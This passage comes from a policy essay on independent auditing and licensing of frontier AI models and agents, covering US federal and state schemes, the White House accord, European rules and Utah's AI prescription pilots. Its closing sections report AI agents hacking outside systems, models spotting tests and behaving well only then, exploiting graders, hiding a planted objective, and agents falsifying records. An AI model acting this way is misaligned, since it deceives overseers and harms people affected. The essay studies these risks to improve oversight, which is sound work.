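The market would also be unusually small. A Gujarat auditor could have fifteen clients, so losing one did its business little harm. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) names only four companies that would need the audits: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The draft doesn't stop a developer from changing verifiers, so a verifier that offended one of the four might lose a quarter of its possible customers.

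The scheme would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, which leaves time for four or five rounds of audits. During those years, states could not enforce laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times. In August, Germer (2026) welcomed a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, but complained that it too lacked truly independent verification. He also wanted companies to record events as they happened, because auditors would otherwise arrive too late to reconstruct them.

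### The companies' proposals and the White House accord

Anthropic and OpenAI published their own plans around the time of the draft Act. Fathom compares all three and prefers the plans closest to the licensed-verifier model, which it invented.

Anthropic accepts in its framework that "self-assessment is not enough". It asks for licensed evaluators, pooled funding to help build the field, and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. The government could block or deter the release of a model that outside evaluators found too risky. OpenAI would let each developer hire its own auditor, have CAISI set only the audit methods, and limit the government to giving advice. Fathom says OpenAI's proposal separates the tester from the company least well of the three. OpenAI has also given useful technical advice, explaining in a guide to outside evaluations that a model's abilities depend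 on its tools, memory and budget, so an auditor who tests the model without them may badly underestimate what it can do.

Meanwhile, the federal government has relied on voluntary agreements. CAISI signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that examiners can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed the safeguards. In June President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies for a month of access before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft asked for 90 days.

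On 29 September Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's preferred name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone and make sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

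On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the report is right, an internal team can find a problem and still not get it fixed, which is a reason to have the outside auditor report directly to the board.

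The accord does not settle who may serve as that auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it neither defines independence nor addresses conflicts of interest, so a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish the favourable result. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the example is still good because nothing in the accord would prevent it.

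### State laws

Illinois went further than Washington in July 2026 by becoming the first state to require outside audits of AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, but the law firm Akerman notes that neither state had a clear way to verify that companies followed them. The Illinois law requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

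The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer does what it promised in its framework. The developer writes the framework, though the law requires it to cover certain subjects, such as catastrophic risk and cybersecurity. A company that promises to test every model for a month but tests for only three weeks could therefore fail, even though one that promises and completes a week of testing could pass. Such an audit can catch false promises, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

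California has focused on regulating auditors. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. One requires a state agency to certify independent verification organizations by January 2028. The other creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on these bills, only registered auditors may offer or conduct AI audits, so registration amounts to a licence. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license verifiers, and Fathom reports that Connecticut has authorised a voluntary trial.

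The table compares the main American schemes.

| Scheme | Who chooses the examiner | Who sets the standard | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Great American AI Act | The developer, among licensed verifiers | Congress and CAISI | A referral to attorneys general, who can go to court |
| Anthropic's framework | Limits on shopping among licensed evaluators | CAISI, for safety outcomes | Government could block release |
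| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer | CAISI, for methods only | Government could give advice |
| Illinois law | The developer | Largely the developer | Fines for violating the law |
| White House accord | The developer | Nobody yet | A board committee oversees repairs |

Most of these schemes still have the audited company pay for the audit, because a developer that hires an examiner normally pays it too. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit assessors and handle their funding. It could work like Gujarat's central pool if the money did not depend on the goodwill of the companies being examined.

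### Europe, Britain and the international standard

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a conformity assessment before anyone sells a high-risk AI system. For most of the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside certifier must assess some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already required outside certification, such as many medical devices. The manufacturer usually chooses and pays that certifier, as PIP did.

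Developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, however, need no certificate under the Act. Those with the riskiest models must evaluate them and reduce the risks, and the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that Europe appointed 60 such experts in June. Few of the American plans would have the regulator choose the examiner in this way. A voluntary code that accompanies the Act also calls for developers to use independent outside evaluators, with an exception for companies that have searched and found none who are qualified.

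The British government is still working towards certification for individual AI auditors. As first steps, its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025 plans a code of ethics and a list of the skills auditors need. It also plans £11 million for new methods of assurance. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from the leading companies by agreement with them.

Some companies already hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue those certificates. It should make the certifiers more competent and consistent. But the certificate covers the company's management system, and a well-managed company can still train a model with hidden faults.

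### What outside examiners have found

Published results are scarce, partly because developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their private information. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems in tests before release, which the developers then fixed. This shows that outsiders can find problems a company has missed, but not how many the outsiders miss. Unusually, Apollo Research refused to issue a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, admitting that the test could not support a verdict.

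An investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gives some idea of the cost. METR examined how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, according to Stan, and OpenAI supplied this free. METR used a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack.

Free access let METR, a small nonprofit, do an investigation it might not have been able to afford. But METR relied on OpenAI, the company it was investigating, for its main tool, and OpenAI could offer less free access next time. The investigating model might also have missed the same things as the model it was investigating, because models in one family may share blind spots. Using another company's model would reduce this risk.

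Accountants are also entering the field. Desai describes a joint service from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company that combines an established examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Quarterly testing replaces old results sooner than annual testing would, but many AI products change several times in a quarter.

### Checklists, costs, scarce auditors and secrecy

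Critics fear that auditors will merely work through a checklist. Brundage and colleagues share this worry and would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope when they find something unexpected. Fathom wants verifiers to examine the model itself instead of the company's paperwork. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as notoriously difficult to build an evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor intended. Freedom to improvise also makes an audit harder for a second team to check, although auditors could record every test so that the second team could rerun a random sample.

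The cost of audits could keep small companies out of the market, as Desai warns. The $500 million threshold in Illinois and in the draft Act answers most of this objection, since no start-up would have to hire an auditor. But voluntary seals could still exclude small developers, who may need a certificate if hospitals and banks begin to buy only from developers that have one. California's registry rules will protect customers from incompetent auditors, but they could also exclude university groups that find faults in models for free and might be unable or unwilling to register.

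Qualified auditors are scarce, and the people who know most about frontier models often work for the companies that make them. Rules that make auditors more independent, such as a waiting period for former employees, further reduce the number who qualify. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, so that one member can provide expertise in security and another in management. This should make it easier to assemble complete teams, but it would do less to relieve the shortage of experts. Independence may still be worth some loss of expertise, as it seems to have been in Italy's towns.

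Secrecy is partly justified, because companies have trade secrets and a public account of how a model helped design a weapon might help someone else design one. Brundage and colleagues propose letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises and publishing a shortened report. The draft Act, by contrast, would exempt audit reports from freedom-of-information requests, so the public might learn little about why a model passed.

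Keeping the test questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but keeping the standard and the verdict secret prevents outsiders from judging the examiner. The White House has gone through its framework for evaluating models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but has no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump in September to release it.

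### The charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the White House accord but told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting the companies to accept responsibility. In November Amodei outlined a stricter law in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators work inside their labs, and it would allow the government to block risky training. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

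The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford the audits, already does some of the testing, and would gain if the rules slowed its competitors. OpenAI has also supported rules that it may find easy to comply with, endorsing the nearly identical state laws as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Stigler would have expected an industry to ask for regulation on terms like these.

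But the charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because no such law exists and nobody can yet show that one has moved policy away from the public interest. For now the charge is a prediction, like Olney's about the railroad commission. Amodei is also asking for a government power that could stop Anthropic's own training, although he may expect officials to use it on others first. As with midwife licensing, a selfish motive would not make the rule a bad one.

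Self-policing, too, can serve an industry's interests. Under the accord that Sacks praised, the companies choose their auditors, no public standard applies, and nobody can fine them for a bad result. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Anthropic's June framework included pooled funding and limits on shopping for lenient evaluators, and both would weaken the company's influence over its examiners. If Anthropic later lobbied to remove these measures from a bill while keeping those that impose costs on its rivals, Sacks would have much better evidence than he has now.

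## Licensing AI systems as practitioners and agents, 2024 to 2026

Some economists and lawyers propose judging an AI system itself before it may write prescriptions or handle a client's money, much as a state judges a physician before she may practise. An audit of the system's developer does not establish whether the system is fit for such work. Utah is trying something close to this proposal. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily relax a state rule for one company's product. An AI system has been prescribing acne treatments there since October 2026.

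### Licences, certificates and registration

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, think such agents may need something like an occupational licence before they work in law, finance or the management of critical infrastructure. To qualify, an agent would need specialised training. Justice Field defended medical licences by arguing that patients cannot judge a physician's learning. Hadfield and Koh have a further reason for licensing agents, since even an agent's maker can't be sure what goal it has learned to pursue. They leave open whether a public office or private firms should issue the licences.

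They also consider requiring every agent that enters into contracts to be registered under the name of a person or company that is legally responsible for what it does. But the law seldom holds people liable for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent, and agents are hard to predict. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that this unpredictability doesn't excuse the people who deploy them. Agents have exceeded their instructions in published incidents, so anyone who deploys one ought to foresee harm of that kind, even if they can't foresee the particular accident.

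A certificate normally describes a system as it was on the day of the test. Blycha and colleagues instead propose software that checks each action against the agent's legal authority at the moment it acts, and they would make that authority revocable. They list empirical validation among their open questions.

Certification could also protect an agent from a competitor. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) considers agents that shop or book travel through a user's own account on a website. The website may have good security reasons to block them, or it may just want the user to keep seeing its advertisements. The paper proposes that a website could not refuse a certified agent merely for being automated. To keep this protection, the agent would need permission that the user could revoke, and would have to keep auditable records and limit how much data it took and how often it sent requests.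 In Zhang and Xu's simulations, this arrangement does better than giving either side complete control, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to describe a real dispute. North Carolina's dentists showed that incumbents may use an unlimited power to exclude against their competitors, and a website that helped write the certification standard could regain some of that power.

In medicine, several proposals borrow from the training of doctors. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition* (2026) draws on "entrustable professional activities", where supervisors let a trainee do each task alone once the trainee has shown competence at it. An AI system could then qualify for one task without qualifying as a doctor. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (Lovén, 2026) points to aviation, where a pilot needs a general certificate and a type rating for a particular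 kind of aircraft.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

The system in Utah belongs to a company called Nolla Health. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives its price as $4.99 a month and up. An adult with mild acne supplies pictures of the face and some medical details, and the system chooses from a short list of approved creams and other topical treatments. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The pilot has three stages, which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes:

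| Stage | What a physician does | Highest error rate still plausible if no errors appear |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it | About 3% |
| Next 500 patients | Reviews the prescriptions afterwards, every day | About 0.6% |
| Later patients | Reviews a sample every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

(In Bruce's account, the second stage ends with the 500th patient, which would leave 400 in it and raise 0.6% to about 0.75%.)

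The last column is based on the chance of seeing no serious mistakes in *n* patients, which is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> if the system makes one with a share *p* of patients. For 500 patients, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. Seeing no serious mistakes in 500 patients makes error rates above 0.6% unlikely, but it can't rule out lower ones. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing in the first stage and a 39% chance in the second. If 50,000 people later used the system, the same mistake would affect about 50 of them.

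Unusual patients are a bigger problem. Suppose 2% of users have another skin condition that looks like acne. The 500 would include only about ten of them, and even if the system handled all ten correctly, it could still misjudge a quarter of such people.

The state faced a similar problem in an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. At first, Doctronic could move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250, so a long run of easy renewals for one kind of drug no longer counts as evidence about another.

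All these figures assume that the physician recognises every mistake. If she catches half, the 0.6% becomes 1.2%. In the first stage, she may check the sixtieth sensible prescription less carefully than the first, and a physician who signs without checking adds no more than the examiner who copies. She has less reason to defer to the system in later reviews, but by then the patient may already be using the cream.

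In the third stage, the chance of catching a harmful update quickly depends heavily on how many cases the physician reads each week. Suppose the system prescribes for 1,000 patients a week, an update makes it prescribe badly for 2% of them, and the physician reads 50 cases. By the end of the first week, 20 patients will have received a bad prescription, and she has a 64% chance of having seen at least one of those cases.

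A newly qualified American doctor also starts under supervision, but it lasts for years, and the doctor sees what happens to patients after treatment. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, argues that the training of medical AI essentially lacks this experience. Nolla's reviews largely lack it too, at least as the company and the state describe them. The reviews compare the system's choice with a physician's opinion, usually before anyone knows whether the treatment worked. If a cream inflames the skin three weeks later, the prescription could already have passed a daily review, and the harm could go unnoticed unless the patient complains and someone connects the complaint with the case.

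Supervisors also see a trainee do many kinds of work and learn whether he admits mistakes, while Nolla's reviewers see one kind of decision several hundred times. The short list probably protects patients more than the reviews do, because it limits the harm from mistakes the reviewers miss.

### Whose licence it is

Nolla's system holds no licence of its own. Every prescription is issued under a supervising physician's licence, and the company must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims itself. Its agreement with the state, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids Nolla to disclaim liability for physical harm in its terms of service and states that the arrangement is not an endorsement. The state can end a pilot at any time, for any reason.

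Lovén asks what a professional credential certifies when someone or something other than its holder made the judgment. In the third stage, most of Nolla's patients will get a prescription in the name of a physician who has not looked at their case. Lovén suggests, among other things, making credential holders strictly liable for any AI output they sign, so that they pay for the harm even if they were careful. This would give physicians a good reason to refuse to sign the output of a system they hadn't examined.

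Utah's AI office has since drafted a law for such systems. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the draft distinguishes three kinds. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a clinician decides. A directive system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a clinician reviews the action later. An integrated autonomous system treats people without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. By these definitions, Nolla's system would be assistive in its first stage and directive in its second. In the third, it would be closer to autonomous, since nobody would review most of its prescriptions.

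It is less clear that a state can permit all this. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that Utah can waive only its own rules and that the system may be a medical device that needs federal approval. Utah's AI office says its pilots do not interfere with federal authority.

### Agreement as a pass mark

Physicians have agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, according to Nolla. Such a figure can depend heavily on how agreement is counted, as the Doctronic pilot shows. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. At least one of the two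 approved in 97% of cases. Counting a renewal as sound if either physician approves it resembles letting a claimant try a second examiner after a refusal. But part of the disagreement was probably ordinary variation between doctors, so the 91% figure may understate how often the AI's recommendations were sound.

Neither number would satisfy the rule for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions in a third pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with more than 98% of Legion's decisions on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. If physicians disputed 3% of a system's decisions in the long run, it would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but almost no chance of passing both. The rule is strict about how often physicians disagree,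 but a pass mark of this kind counts a fatal mistake the same as a minor objection.

Doctronic's own physicians judged its cases, although the state has started an independent review. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is also one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. Both companies therefore employ their own examiners. The state has some protection because it audits the companies' main figures and plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. It could cheaply add a real back-check by sending the system invented patients, with photographs of conditions that dermatologists had already diagnosed, without telling the company which patients were invented.

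In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned about only after it began. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the request because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. It said the board's role was advisory but promised to involve the board more. A working group of board members now discusses proposals with the state's AI office.

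The board's letter warned against financial motives, and the state answered that it had no interest in any company's profits. Neither side is an entirely neutral examiner. Physicians may lose work to software that renews prescriptions, much as London's censors could lose patients to anyone they admitted. The AI office must foster innovation as well as protect the public. The board's suspicion may still be useful, because it gives someone other than the applicant and its sponsor a reason to look for faults.

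### What a licence assumes about its holder

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) notes that modern AI systems do well on questions in the style of medical licensing examinations. When a person does well, the result also suggests abilities that the exam doesn't test, because people who can answer such questions have usually spent years in classrooms and wards. A language model can learn the answers without that training. Lovén argues more generally that institutions long relied on competent-looking work coming from competent people, and that AI has made such work easy to produce without competence.

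A person's licence also covers only one practitioner. Suppose one in 200 candidates who pass a medical examination has a dangerous gap in knowledge. Among 1,000 new doctors, about five will have such a gap, probably not all the same one, and most patients will never see any of those doctors. If a state licenses a single AI system using an equally good test, there is a one in 200 chance that every patient is exposed to the same gap. The average harm is equal, but with the AI system it comes all at once, and no better-trained colleague is likely to be nearby to notice. Hadfield and Koh warn that copying the same agent within and between firms could make errors across the economy more alike.

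A licensed AI system can also change after it is examined. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. Agents that act and adapt on their own fit both assumptions poorly. The paper describes Anthropic's experiment with an AI agent that ran a vending machine. An improved version did much better in the company's own offices, but with *Wall Street Journal* staff as its customers, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

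Updates make AI systems harder to license. When Doctronic's reviewers judged that 31% of the AI's refusals to renew prescriptions were too cautious, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more. That might well help patients, but the reviewers had assessed a more cautious system. Britain makes doctors renew their licences every five years, which would be far too slow for an AI system. An examiner could instead run each new version on every case from the earlier stages and read only the answers that had changed, which nobody can do with a doctor. This would work less well if the developer had trained the new version on the same cases.

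The threat of losing a licence is supposed to keep a doctor honest, but it may not deter software. Hadfield and Koh discuss giving agents legal personality and assets that a court could seize. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026), who works for the foundation behind a digital currency, proposes that agents put up a stake in that currency and lose it when their logs show a violation. Such a fine deters an agent only if its training has given it goals that money serves. Otherwise, the penalty has to deter the company that runs the agent or the person who signs for it, and the rule for honest auditing, *p* × *L* > *G*, applies to them.

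Withdrawing an AI system's licence is worthwhile even when it deters nobody, because it lets a state stop every copy on the same day if the operator complies. The system also cannot set up an unlicensed practice in another town, as a person could.

### Training to the test

Nolla's reviewers need to know only whether the system chooses suitable creams. A licence for an agent that manages people's savings would also have to cover its disposition, including what it does when dishonesty would be more profitable. Examiners can test this, but a developer can train a model to pass the tests.

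Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic studied the problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), using older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories of AIs behaving well, also helped. Training the model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score too, but not its results in separate audits. An examiner who saw only the test score could not have distinguished the two kinds of improvement.

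A model can also learn to score well by exploiting its grader's mistakes. Developers increasingly use one AI system to grade another during training, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that each round gives the model another chance to do this. If a licensing body then used the same grader, the model would pass by exploiting the same mistakes. The paper recommends treating such models as experimental in high-risk uses that involve open-ended clinical judgment, until an independent trial supports the use. It found no study that had compared AI-made and clinician-made training labels on clinical measures independent of the grader.

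Recent models often detect when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, so a model could also pass by behaving well only during tests. This matters less for a system that picks acne creams from a list than for a general agent, which has many more ways to misbehave and many more clues about whether it is being tested.

### Searching for a planted objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted a bad disposition in a model to test whether auditors could find it. They trained the model to pursue high scores from the programs that grade AI answers, including by exploiting the programs' supposed quirks. One invented quirk was that the programs scored recipes higher if they contained chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. The model also learned to conceal its objective. Four teams who knew nothing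 about this training then investigated the model, and three found the objective.

The three successful teams could examine the model's internals and training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only talk to the model as an ordinary customer would. One failure proves little, but it suggests that a licensing body should ask for more than the chance to talk to the finished model.

Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI auditors. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken et al., 2025) reported that a single automated investigation found the answer 13% of the time, and that pooling many investigations raised this to 42%. Those auditors ran on 2025 models. Current auditors are much more capable, but so are the models they would have to examine.

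Every team in the first exercise investigated a model that had a hidden objective, so the exercise measured how often auditors miss one but not how often they would report one in a model that has none. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident in ordinary training, because researchers have to make it distinct enough that they can tell when someone has found it.

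### Checking more than the test

Using varied tests partly counters training to the test. Kutasov and colleagues needed audits that did not resemble the test to see that one kind of training had failed to generalise. A licensing body could likewise keep several dissimilar sets of tests, publish what they cover but not the questions, and retire a set once developers have learned it.

Inspecting a model's internals may reveal that it has recognised a test, as Anthropic's auditors found with Claude Mythos 5.2, or that it is pursuing a goal it doesn't mention. Such evidence would be harder to fake than the model's answers, but interpreting it takes scarce expertise and the developer's cooperation, and the methods still miss things.

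Monitoring in ordinary use is less artificial than a test, and it continues after an update. To be useful, it has to cover a whole task, as Ignatius's rule covered a whole train of thought. An agent told to cut a clinic's costs might compare suppliers, negotiate a discount, and then delete the complaints about the cheapest supplier. A reviewer who samples single actions could easily miss the deletion.

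Monitoring finds many faults only after they have done harm, so it suits work where mistakes are small and reversible, such as treating mild acne. It also depends on reliable records, and Hadfield and Koh point out that agents may be able to erase or falsify records of their own conduct, so someone else has to keep them, preferably not the company that earns money from the agent.
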